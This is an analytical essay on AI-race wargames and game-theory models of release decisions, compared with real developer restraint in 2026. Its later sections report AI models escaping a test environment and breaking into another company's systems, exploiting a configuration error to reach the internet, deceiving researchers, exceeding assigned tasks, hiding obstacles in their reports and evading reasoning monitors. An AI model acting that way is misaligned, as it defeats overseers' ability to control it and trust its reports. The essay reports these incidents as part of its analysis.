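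The number of sessions makes these findings look more independent than they are. RAND has also published a synthesis of 26 games in five scenarios, including Cyber Surprise, and its *Infinite Potential* report on Europe covers 17 games. The dates and some of the scenarios overlap, so adding up the totals could count some games more than once. RAND designed the scenarios and analysed the notes itself, and made small changes to Robot Insurgency between sessions. Smith and colleagues say they will look for trends once they have enough runs of a single scenario to judge which policies would work best.

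### Tsunami and Breakwater

Two other RAND games simulate competition between states over a longer period than a single crisis meeting. Tsunami is about how national leaders might develop AGI and integrate it into their societies while dealing with economic, military and cultural problems. RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) presents lessons about how nations might behave and how to design such games. Tsunami covers deployment, so it comes closer to a release decision than the Day After exercises do. But national leaders have to weigh military strength and social disruption, while a company also has to consider investors, customers and domestic rivals.

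Breakwater is about preventive attacks. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) examines when the United States or China might use cyberattacks or military force against the other's AI programme, to secure a lead or to stop the other from reaching AGI first. It also covers how beliefs about the speed of AI development affect the risks each side will take, and what makes the competition more or less stable.

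RAND calls its results initial observations and hypotheses from early plays, so they can't establish how likely an attack would be. The attacks by second-placed teams in Intelligence Rising are a reason to look for the same behaviour in Breakwater. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* sets out a framework of variables that increase or reduce the pressure for preventive war, which could help researchers choose which conditions to vary.

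In RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026), David Frelinger and Karl Mueller argue that treating AI as a winner-takes-all race is dangerous, because countries then act on expectations about a technology that does not yet exist, which leaves a lot of room for misunderstanding. If they are right, designers who tell players that the first to reach AGI will dominate the world have built one of the main causes of conflict into the game.

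The threat of attack also makes extra testing riskier for a company. If a foreign state has a 5% chance of sabotaging the company's work each month, the chance of at least one attack during six months of tests is about 26%. The company might release early to avoid that risk, or improve its security and keep testing. Breakwater could suggest what makes such an attack more likely, but a game needs a player with the company's interests and options to show how the company would respond.

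### The developer's missing choice

In most of these games, the designers have already decided what the developer does:

| Game | What players decide | What the scenario fixes | Can a developer delay, restrict or release a system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsunami | How a country develops and adopts AGI | Economic, military and cultural problems | The focus is on national leaders' choices |
| Breakwater | Whether to attack a rival's AI programme | A race between the United States and China | The focus is on attacks by states |
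| Cyber Surprise | How the United States should respond | China is already using LING MAO | No |
| Two Moonshots | Whether and how to help an American company | The company claims to have AGI and asks for support | No |
| Robot Insurgency | How to respond to the attack and contain the AI agents | The agents are already out of control | No |
| Societal Warfare | How to respond to foreign influence and attacks | China exploits public distrust of AI | No |

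RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes exercises developed by RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian AI research institute. In each of three sessions, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed model, to carry out cyberattacks. In the second turn, a competitor released an open-weight model with equal capabilities and few safeguards, and the government lost the leverage it had in the first turn.

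The exercise shows why one developer's release can make another's restraint less effective. A government could press FlowGPT's developer to restrict access, but criminals could switch to the competitor's open-weight model. The exercise can't show why the competitor released that model, or whether FlowGPT's developer would have weakened its own safeguards to keep its customers. If players ran the two companies and chose their safeguards before the crisis began, the same scenario could simulate a release race.

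Two Moonshots gives more indirect evidence about commercial pressure, because it shows what a company might gain by claiming to have AGI. Players often recommended investing capital and relaxing energy regulations to help AI companies, and they identified ways to give labs access to sensitive or even classified data. A company that expected this help might announce a breakthrough before fully checking it, especially if it thought a rival would otherwise get the support. The players also wanted the government to be able to check the company's claims, which would make a premature announcement less rewarding. A game in which someone plays the company could test how strongly a company would respond to either incentive.

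AI companies run crisis exercises too. In October 2026, NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident* and Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* relayed an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and others were privately working through scenarios for a major incident. According to the report, much of the planning focused on how the public and politicians would react.

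## Where comparison with military crises misleads

Many role-play games about advanced AI are modeled, with good reason, on military wargames. Gruetzemacher and colleagues drew more on traditional wargames than on business ones when they designed Intelligence Rising, and RAND's exercises mostly cast players as government advisers in a crisis. But a company deciding whether to release a model faces different dangers, rules and rewards from a government under attack. If designers overlook these differences, players may rush because of the crisis scenario rather than because of competition.

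### The case for the comparison

Rivals in AI can misjudge each other much as rival armies do. Inspectors can't count AI capability the way they count missiles, and tests of it are imprecise. Rendall and colleagues warn that two states could go to war, each believing it had a good chance of winning. Hidden cyberattacks would add to the confusion, because a state might enter a confrontation unaware that its rival had already broken into its systems.

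Spies can also steal the technology. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) claims that a state could use a single unknown flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, a workplace messaging service, to spy on AI projects at most companies. Governments also take sides. In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence.

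A government that fears permanent defeat may accept enormous risks. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that similar reasoning could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI. In the Armstrong model, it takes little enmity to accept such a risk. Suppose a state is sure to beat its rival if it races, but at some risk of disaster, and the rival will win safely if it doesn't. Racing is worth 1 minus the risk and holding back is worth 1 minus the state's enmity, so the state races whenever the risk is smaller than its enmity. A government that minds a rival's safe win only a third as much as a disaster would accept a risk of up to 33%. By contrast, the physicist Arthur Compton set three in a million as the highest acceptable chance that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

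### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think these fears could also produce restraint. Under mutual assured destruction, nuclear powers don't attack each other because they expect retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues propose an equivalent for AI called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which any state that tries to dominate the world through AI expects its rivals to sabotage the project. A rival would begin by spying. It could then secretly corrupt the training data or the model, openly attack a data centre's cooling or power, and as a last resort bomb the building. Hendrycks and colleagues believe this is already the default because data centres are so hard to protect. Building one underground could take three to five times as long, and spies could still get in.

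*Against racing to AGI* argues that deterrence is promising but probably could not stop AI progress permanently. It also warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, states could deter each other only by threatening missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, use the military comparison to argue against racing at all. People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states put their survival first. But a rival that believed the same would have a strong reason to go to war before it lost the race.

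This debate is about which AI projects states will allow to continue. Military crises are a suitable model for that question, and for RAND's Breakwater, which examines when rivals would attack each other's AI programmes. A release decision is different. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves want states to distinguish destabilising projects from data centres that only run AI services for consumers, so the threat of sabotage gives a company little reason to spend another month testing a chatbot. A public launch might even alarm a foreign government less than keeping the same model inside the company, where it could speed up research unseen.

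*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, 2025), a collection by security specialists, argues that traditional arms control is a poor fit for artificial general intelligence, though its contributors disagree about where the greatest danger lies. It proposes alternatives, including an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses.

### What talk of a race can do

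*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) warned that describing AI development as a race could itself encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. For example, in the assurance game with the payoffs used earlier, a developer should wait if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to wait. A speech that lowered that estimate from 60% to 40% would make releasing the better choice, even if the rival's plans hadn't changed.

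Some evidence suggests that the race between states is partly a story. Chatham House (2023) listed this race among four core assumptions of AI policy that it disputed. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology companies promoting the idea in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. Wang, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, is among the executives who have argued for years that the United States and China are in a race. Rendall and colleagues add that neither country has imposed the secrecy of the nuclear arms race, and that Washington has let Nvidia sell some advanced chips to China. But they think China may feel compelled to race if the story becomes widely accepted.

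Companies may still be competing with each other, but designers should treat the word "race" as part of the experiment. Fernández Domingos and Han told all their participants that they were in a race for "technological supremacy", so we can't tell from their results how much that wording mattered. Another experiment could give half the players that description and tell the other half that they run companies with similar products, with the same payoffs for both groups.

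### Harm from the developer's own product

In a military crisis, players mostly worry about what the other side will do to them, and waiting can leave them exposed. Much of the danger in a release decision comes from the developer's own product, and waiting gives the developer time to reduce it. The developer can also learn about the danger more easily. Players in RAND's Cyber Surprise could not find out who was behind the attacks, but a company with two unexplained test results can run the tests again.

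Nuclear power may be a closer comparison for AI accidents than nuclear weapons are. A serious accident at one reactor can turn the public against the whole industry, so each operator has a selfish reason to want its rivals to be safe. An AI company might lose customers or face stricter rules because of a competitor's failure. Rendall and colleagues think that joint research on AI safety could succeed even if other forms of cooperation fail, because the first developer to deploy superintelligence would then be more likely to know how to control it.

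A simulation could give each company ambiguous test results and let it pay for more tests or share what it finds. It should also record harm to the company, its rivals and the public separately. If players see only one score for winning, they cannot show whether they care who gets hurt.

### Many releases

A crisis game usually covers one emergency, while companies release one model after another and often give each to a few customers first. Companies that expect to make more release decisions may be able to show restraint that would not be possible if they had only one decision to make.

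In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, mutual waiting pays 3, a lone release pays 5 and mutual release pays 1. If the companies meet once, both release. Suppose instead that after each decision there is a probability *d* that they will face another like it. Each company waits until its rival releases early, and from then on releases early every time. A company that keeps waiting expects a total of 3/(1 − *d*). One that breaks the pattern gets 5 now and 1 in each later decision, for a total of 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Waiting is at least as good when

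3 ≥ 5(1 − *d*) + *d*, which simplifies to *d* ≥ 1/2.

Restraint can therefore last if there is at least a 50% chance of another comparable decision. Players who believe that the current crisis will settle everything have a *d* close to zero, as do players on the last turn of Intelligence Rising. A release simulation should include several launches, carry customers and reputations from each launch to the next, and end at a time that players can't predict.

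The calculation assumes that no single launch is worth far more than the others. In *To regulate or not*, retaliation failed in short races because a lead of half a step was enough to win a prize worth more than all other earnings.

### Customers, investors and courts

Losing some customers is usually less serious than losing a war. Suppose a company has revenue of $1 billion a month, and launching a month after its rival would cost it 4% of its revenue for a year, or $480 million. If a month of extra testing cut the chance of a $10 billion failure from 8% to 2%, it would reduce the expected loss by $600 million, so the company should wait. If the company would bear only 60% of the damage, the testing would reduce its own expected loss by only $360 million, and it would do better to launch without the extra month.

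These invented figures show the kind of trade-off that disappears when a scenario treats second place as national defeat. Some companies do face something like a fight for survival. A start-up about to run out of money may close if it misses a launch. A simulation could include both a start-up and a large established company, with other players acting as their investors and customers.

Companies also answer to courts and regulators. Hendrycks and colleagues base their account of competition between states on an international system with no central authority, but companies in one country are subject to one. Suppose that lawsuits and fines reduce a developer's payoff in the prisoner's dilemma by an average of 2.5 points for each early release. A lone releaser would get 2.5 and two releasers would get −1.5 each, so waiting would be better whatever the rival did. If the average reduction were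 only 1.5 points, a lone releaser would get 3.5 and two would get −0.5 each, which would make it a game of chicken. Weak liability could therefore make a release race more like a military standoff, while stronger liability could end the race.

Competition law can also make restraint harder for companies than for governments. Two governments can sign a treaty to slow down, but the United States and the European Union generally forbid rival companies from agreeing to limit what they sell. Two companies that wanted to postpone their launches together might therefore need a regulator's approval. A game that lets them agree to a pause without approval makes cooperation too easy, and a game with no regulator leaves out one way they could cooperate.

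### Taking a release back

A company can often restrict or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, whereas a government can't recall a missile strike. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of containing a fault that would cause 100 units of harm if everyone used it. Releasing it to everyone immediately would cause 10 units of harm on average. If the developer first released it to 1% of users, the fault would cause 1 unit of harm, and the developer would have an 80% chance of noticing it and withdrawing the model. If the developer released the model to everyone whenever it didn't notice a fault, the average harm would be 0.1 × (1 + 0.2 × 100), or 2.1 units.

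A developer can't withdraw a model once its weights are public. It can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, but doing so won't undo harm that has already happened, and the company may hesitate if its customers depend on the model or a rival is ready to take them. Governments can also reverse some military moves, such as by lifting a blockade or ordering troops to stand down, so the contrast with military crises is only partial.

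A game whose only options are Release and Wait can't show whether competition makes developers skip a limited release, publish the weights or ignore early signs of a fault. Intelligence Rising could add a limited release with its own dice roll before the final release, and let the team withdraw the system if that roll goes badly.

### Is there a finish line?

In the public record so far, leading AI models have repeatedly been overtaken, whereas many games about advanced AI assume that whoever reaches a certain level first will win. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into a single score for each model. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models took the lead and kept it for a median of about seven weeks. The longest of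 these leads, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

Companies keep the lead for longer than models do, because a company sometimes replaces its own leading model. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before o1 replaced it, so OpenAI was ahead for 194 days in a row. According to Epoch AI's list of record-setting models, OpenAI's o3 took the lead in April 2025. It was followed by o3-pro and GPT-5, and together the three led for 174 days. According to Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, the lead has passed between companies only 12 times since March 2023, although that count runs to a later, unstated date.

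The gap between countries may be even longer. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, released in May 2026, scored slightly lower than Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released six months earlier. A game between the United States and China could therefore reasonably include a longer lead than one between two American companies.

Some of the changes at the top were also too small to mean much. Epoch AI counts any increase as a new lead, even one within the margin of error. In its June 2026 data, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.29 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.00, each with a confidence interval more than 11 points wide. Epoch also warns that developers can tune their models for benchmarks. The index mostly covers released models, so it can't show whether a company has a better one in-house. Players in a simulation should therefore get imprecise evidence of who is ahead, not an exact ranking.

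The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* interprets the record as evidence of much fiercer competition. Fast turnover weakens the argument that falling behind is permanent, but it can still be a reason to hurry. If a rival's better model is due in seven weeks, a developer that spends five more weeks on tests loses five of its seven weeks in the lead, which is a large loss even if being second for a while would do it little harm.

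It also weakens Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 argument for racing, which Rendall and colleagues discuss. He wanted the United States to build a large lead so that it could later use part of that lead to make AI safe. An American company seven weeks ahead of another could spend at most seven weeks on safety before its rival caught up, unless both slowed down.

### If AI speeds up its own development

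Past turnover doesn't rule out a lasting lead. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a developer running 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take a year. They think the first developer to do this might stay ahead for years or indefinitely. The Epoch record can't refute this, because no company had fully automated its AI research in the years it covers.

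Suppose a follower is seven weeks behind when the leader's progress becomes ten times faster. By the time the follower reaches the point where the leader sped up, the leader has made progress that would have taken 70 weeks at the old pace. If both then continue at the new pace, the follower is still seven weeks behind, but the gap in capability is ten times as large. Whether the lead lasts depends on what the leader can do with that advantage in seven weeks, and on whether the follower can steal the technology. Rendall and colleagues also report the sceptics' view that even brilliant ideas would have to go through procurement and production, which would limit how quickly they could change the economy.

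This is the best argument for keeping a finish line in some simulations. Designers could give every launch a small chance, known to players, of starting rapid acceleration, so they don't have to decide whether a finish line exists. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, restraint can last if the chance that the current decision is the last comparable one is at most one half. If the company in front when acceleration began also won a large prize, restraint would break down at a lower chance.

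### Threats and reassurance

A poor comparison can also lead to bad advice. In a game of chicken, a player gains by making it impossible for itself to back down. A developer could sign contracts with heavy penalties for a late launch and tell its rival about them. With the payoffs used earlier, the rival would then get 0 by waiting and −5 by releasing, so it would wait and the committed developer would get 5. In the assurance game, the same contracts would lead the rival to release too, and each would get 1 instead of 3.

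Reassuring a rival helps in the assurance game but backfires in chicken, while threats do the reverse. In the prisoner's dilemma, neither threats nor promises change what a self-interested rival does, so changing its behavior requires changing the payoffs, for example through liability.

Imperfect verification can still help. Suppose a developer in the assurance game thinks its rival is 40% likely to wait, so it plans to release. An outside auditor then inspects the rival and reports that it is still testing. The auditor would report this 90% of the time if the rival really was waiting, and 20% of the time if it was secretly preparing to launch. The developer should now think its rival is 0.36/(0.36 + 0.12), or 75%, likely to wait, which is high enough to make waiting the better choice. If the payoff from releasing alone were 2.9 instead of 2, the developer would need to be about 91% sure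 that its rival would wait, and the auditor could miss no more than 6% of secret launches.

Since nobody knows which game real developers are in, a simulation could test which one its players think they are in. Researchers would give some groups reliable proof that the rival will wait, and others reliable proof that it will release. Players who care only about their own payoffs would respond as follows:

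| Game that players think they are in | Response if the rival will wait | Response if the rival will release |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Release | Release |
| Assurance game | Wait | Release |
| Chicken | Release | Wait |

If players waited in both cases, they would probably have reasons for caution that have nothing to do with the rival.

### Patent races and business wargames

Patent races are a more natural comparison for companies, because the players invest money to win a commercial prize. But a patent gives the winner a legal right to exclude others, whereas launching an AI model doesn't stop a rival from launching a better one a few weeks later. Patent-race experiments therefore exaggerate the value of being first. They also usually leave out harm to the public, so they are more useful for studying how much companies invest than how carefully they test.

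Companies also run wargames, in which players can respond to a competitor's new product or a broken supply chain. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, these games have become more common over the past two decades and work particularly well for planning responses to supply problems and cyberattacks. Players in these games can choose prices, products and launch dates, but most games about AI crises don't include those choices.

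There is little academic research on business wargames, possibly because few academics have access to the large organisations that benefit most from these games. The best-known commercial success in Gruetzemacher and colleagues' review came from scenario planning, a related method that helped Shell cope with the 1973 oil crisis better than its competitors. This makes it hard to tell how well business wargames predict what companies do. A game that one company pays for is also likely to focus on that company's success, so a designer who borrowed the format would have to add the public's losses to the game.

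### What a release simulation needs

A release simulation could start with three companies in the same country, each with customers, a limited budget and a new model with some unexplained test results. Each turn would represent two weeks. The companies would decide how much testing to pay for, who could use the model, and what to tell their rivals and the regulator. Other players would represent the regulator, investors and major customers. Faults would appear only after some people had used the model. The company could then restrict the model, withdraw it or leave it available, but it could not undo publishing the weights.

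The designers would also have to make waiting interesting. The War on the Rocks essay points out that wargames give players a strong and unrealistic bias towards action. Someone who has given up an afternoon to play may not want to choose "keep testing" three times in a row. Turns spent testing should therefore bring new results to interpret, arguments between engineers and sales staff, and offers from customers. Some turns should also pass without a crisis.

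An explicit goal in the players' instructions could also determine the result, as it may have done in the War on the Rocks trial. The instructions could instead describe what the company's investors, staff and customers want, and let the players decide what matters most.

Measuring competitive pressure by running the game with and without rivals would take many groups. Suppose half the teams with rivals released before finishing their tests, and a quarter of those without rivals did. Researchers would need about 58 separate games of each kind, counting one company team from each, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. This would be much more practical with a simple game that takes an hour than with one that takes all afternoon.

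## How simulated choices compare with real release decisions

Between April 2025 and November 2026, AI companies wrote rules for dealing with careless rivals, paused training, restricted one major launch and cancelled another. To compare the simulations with these events, we need to turn the simulation results into testable predictions.

| Prediction | Basis in the simulations | What would count against it |
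|---|---|---|
| Developers never delay a release over safety | No team in Intelligence Rising did | A single such delay |
| Developers answer a rival's haste with haste | Laboratory players chose Unsafe more often after an opponent had | Developers test for just as long after a rival's hasty launch |
| Developers take more risk when behind | Weak and mixed results from people and language models | Trailing developers test as much as leaders do |
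| Developers keep commitments only if others do | Simulated developers played Safe only with partners that had signed | A developer keeps a costly promise after its rivals break theirs |

One delayed release is enough to refute the claim that developers never delay. The other predictions describe tendencies, so testing them requires many release decisions, including some made when no rival was rushing or ahead.

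### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities, High and Critical, and requires safeguards at each. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that kind of capability. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

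Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the line in which OpenAI said it "may adjust" its requirements. The next sentence of OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets conditions, including one on overall risk and one that keeps OpenAI's safeguards stronger than the rival's. Suppose we could score safeguards from 0 to 100, and OpenAI is at 80 when a rival releases a model at 40. OpenAI could drop to 41. A rival with the same clause could not then go lower, because OpenAI's safeguards would still be stronger than its own. But if a third company released a model at 20, both could drop to 21. Companies could therefore lower their safeguards to just above those of the least careful company, unless the condition on overall risk stopped them sooner.

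A rival's release can also affect OpenAI's decisions through the company's Safety Advisory Group, which considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. This effect is less visible because the framework does not require OpenAI to make an announcement at that step.

The clause shows that OpenAI expected rivals' behaviour to matter, but it does not show that OpenAI has ever lowered a safeguard in response. OpenAI did not invoke the clause in either of its two main announcements about the safety of its Astra model. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Competitive pressure could explain that, but so could the automated tests that OpenAI introduced to keep up with more frequent releases.

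### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge

Anthropic had promised to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem in which, if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

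This is the clearest documented case of a developer loosening a safety rule because of its rivals. But Anthropic also wrote that the situation it described had not yet arisen. Anthropic was responding to haste it expected, whereas the laboratory players responded to a move they had just seen.

Other reasons may have contributed. Anthropic said that fixed lists of controls for future models had proved too rigid, and that it could not yet specify which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold. An open-ended promise to pause could also have become very expensive, and a company that wants to avoid that expense has a reason to emphasise its rivals' behaviour when explaining the change.

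Some promises in the new policy depend on competitors. These promises mostly concern "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could fit two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year.

- If Anthropic has a significant lead in building such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has that lead.
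- If every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, it will match or exceed them, and delay if necessary.
- If one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

None of these promises requires a delay in a close race against a careless competitor. That is also where a leader in the Armstrong model can take the fewest precautions and still win. The promise to match careful competitors is close to the best strategy in an assurance game, but it requires strong evidence that every competitor is careful. If Anthropic were 90% sure that each of five competitors was careful, and its doubts were independent, it would be only 59% sure that all five were. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July 2026 and kept an appendix on competitors.

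The policy therefore allows Anthropic to take more risk when it is behind and to make its restraint depend on what others do. The policy can't show that Anthropic behaves this way, because the company withdrew its old pledge before it had to choose between pausing and breaking it.

### Pauses in training

Three kinds of restraint are easy to confuse. Pausing a training run delays future models while existing products stay on sale. A restricted launch releases a new model but limits who can use it or what it will do. Cancelling a release keeps a planned product off the market.

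OpenAI paused training twice in 2026. In July, its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company then stopped some of its most advanced training for two weeks to improve isolation, monitoring and the models' compliance with restrictions. OpenAI held back some larger runs for longer and restarted a major one on 28 August.

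On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and allowed the rest to continue. The 2025 framework called for halting further development of Critical models until OpenAI had specified suitable safeguards. It is debatable whether the partial pause met that standard, since OpenAI had not yet concluded that Astra was Critical.

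The other pause began on 20 September, after a model in training exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI resumed training 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. (NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, which doesn't fit an 11-day pause.) The company now trains its most advanced models without internet access. It explained that agents testing its defences had found weaknesses in almost every service with limited access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

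OpenAI published its post about the restart on 23 October, about three weeks after training had resumed. A competitor that had decided to hold back for as long as OpenAI did, and relied on that post, would have waited about three weeks too long. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden progress of this kind undermines restraint.

In both cases, OpenAI said it paused to stop its own models from taking unauthorised actions. The pauses gave its main rival, Anthropic, some time, although Anthropic had also disclosed incidents in which its models acted without permission on other organisations' systems. OpenAI also had reasons to pause that were unrelated to competition, so a developer with no rivals might have done the same. It told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and each further incident could have brought lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation.

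### The restricted launch of GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so. The company said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release over several weeks while it strengthened its safeguards. It launched the model that month but at first gave only a small group of testers access for advanced cybersecurity work. Security teams would get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

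OpenAI said it was concerned that criminals might use Astra to attack well-protected systems, and that the model might take harmful actions on its own. In tests where people or programs tried to trick the model into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. This was a commercial cost, although the company could still sell the model for most other purposes.

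If OpenAI's account is accurate, the rule that developers never delay a release over safety is false. The narrower result from Intelligence Rising still holds, because its teams were deciding whether to deploy RTAI, a step that usually ended the game. By contrast, OpenAI expected to release more models after Astra and could loosen its restrictions later.

Rivals' behaviour may have made restraint easier for OpenAI. In the spring, Anthropic had limited Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find unknown security flaws, to selected partners. OpenAI soon announced restricted access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, which Business Today (2026) called a response to Mythos. OpenAI had matched both its rival's launch and its caution, which a simulation with only Safe and Unsafe moves can't represent. By September, restricting a powerful cybersecurity model was less likely to send customers to Anthropic, because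 Anthropic had restricted its own. OpenAI may also have wanted to avoid liability for attacks, or to follow its own framework.

### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but the Wall Street Journal reported in late September that the company had cancelled the launch. Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026) relays that the model had ignored instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI said the model fell short at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

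OpenAI gave up a launch that was only weeks away, which is stronger evidence of restraint than a training pause. It was competing with Anthropic for business customers at the time, but it still had new products to sell because it had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two smaller models the week before.

The cancellation could also have been ordinary quality control. A business would not want an assistant that misreports its work and opens apps without permission, even if it had no other supplier. The news also came during the September training pause, so both decisions may have been part of one response to the same security problems.

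OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. It had originally planned an upgrade for October, so customers waited between 17 and 47 days longer, depending on the planned date. That is a substantial delay, since a top-ranked model typically leads for only about seven weeks.

It is less clear that OpenAI had solved the problem. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes the company's finding that the new model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on this behaviour, called "blocker deception". The new model was also better at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests.

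OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of how the model reported its work. We would need scores for both models on the same test to tell whether GPT-6.2 reported its work better. If it didn't, OpenAI may have accepted in November a fault it had rejected in September. Competitive pressure could explain that, since Anthropic was only days from its stock-market debut. But OpenAI had also tightened its default restrictions on cybersecurity requests and built a central system that can stop a model's tasks, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). The company may have decided that these protections made the remaining faults acceptable. It also cut the price for developers by 20%, so it was competing harder on price while restricting what the model would do.

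### Meta's delay

Meta may be a second example. In September, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He was suggesting at the time that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, and the delay supported his argument because it showed a company restraining itself without an agreement.

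His statement is weaker evidence than OpenAI's documents. Without the original launch date and the test results, outsiders can't tell how long the delay was or whether the model had other problems. If Meta was behind its competitors, the delay would show that trailing developers don't always rush, but they could still take more risks on average than leaders do.

### Pledges to slow down

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay calling on the industry to slow down. He said Anthropic would give independent auditors permanent access to its systems, similar to what its employees have, and asked competitors to do the same. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed within an hour, according to an opinion piece in Common Dreams (2026). The news agency ANI reported that Altman also pledged to match the commitment on auditors.

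Amodei promised access for auditors without waiting for other developers, so developers can make commitments without a rival's agreement. But giving auditors access is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a launch. It could also make later delays easier by giving rivals evidence that a delay is real.

We would expect Altman's quick reply both from a developer that cooperates when others do and from a company worried about its reputation. OpenAI's agents had broken into another company two months earlier, so refusing to admit auditors would have looked bad. Replying within an hour also took little effort, since the work of admitting auditors came later.

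Whether developers keep such promises is more important. In October, the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, according to NDTV. Outside evaluators therefore had some access, but not necessarily the permanent access Altman had promised.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, its first public model to reach the High level for self-improvement, about nine weeks after Altman's reply. The 2025 framework compares that level to giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. The release did not break the pledge on auditors, which set no limit on speed. But it does show that agreeing to slow down commits a company to little when nobody has specified what would count as too fast.

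Amodei's and Altman's promises carried no penalty for breaking them, unlike the commitments that worked in Han and colleagues' simulations. The next day, President Trump said "Whoever wins AI wins" as he dismissed calls for guardrails.

### Why these decisions don't measure competitive pressure

Measuring competitive pressure requires knowing what each developer would have done without rivals, which nobody can observe. Suppose GPT-6.2 Astra reached customers 47 days after the planned launch of GPT-6.1. If OpenAI would have waited 180 days without competitors, pressure shortened the delay by 133 days, but if it would have waited 47 days anyway, pressure made no difference. The public delay is the same in both cases, so a developer can appear restrained even when competition strongly affected its decision.

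Companies also choose much of what the public learns about their release decisions. Suppose developers make 40 decisions, delaying 10 releases for safety and rushing 30. If they disclose 80% of the delays and 10% of the rushed releases, the public will see eight delays and three rushed releases. Developers would appear to delay 73% of the time, when the true figure was 25%. Public information could instead understate how often developers delay if companies hid delays to avoid alarming investors, or if journalists mostly heard from unhappy employees.

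The real cases are also less independent than they seem. Most of the detailed examples come from OpenAI between July and November 2026, and several followed from the same worries about agents escaping control. We selected them because they showed restraint, so we can't use them to estimate how often developers hold back.

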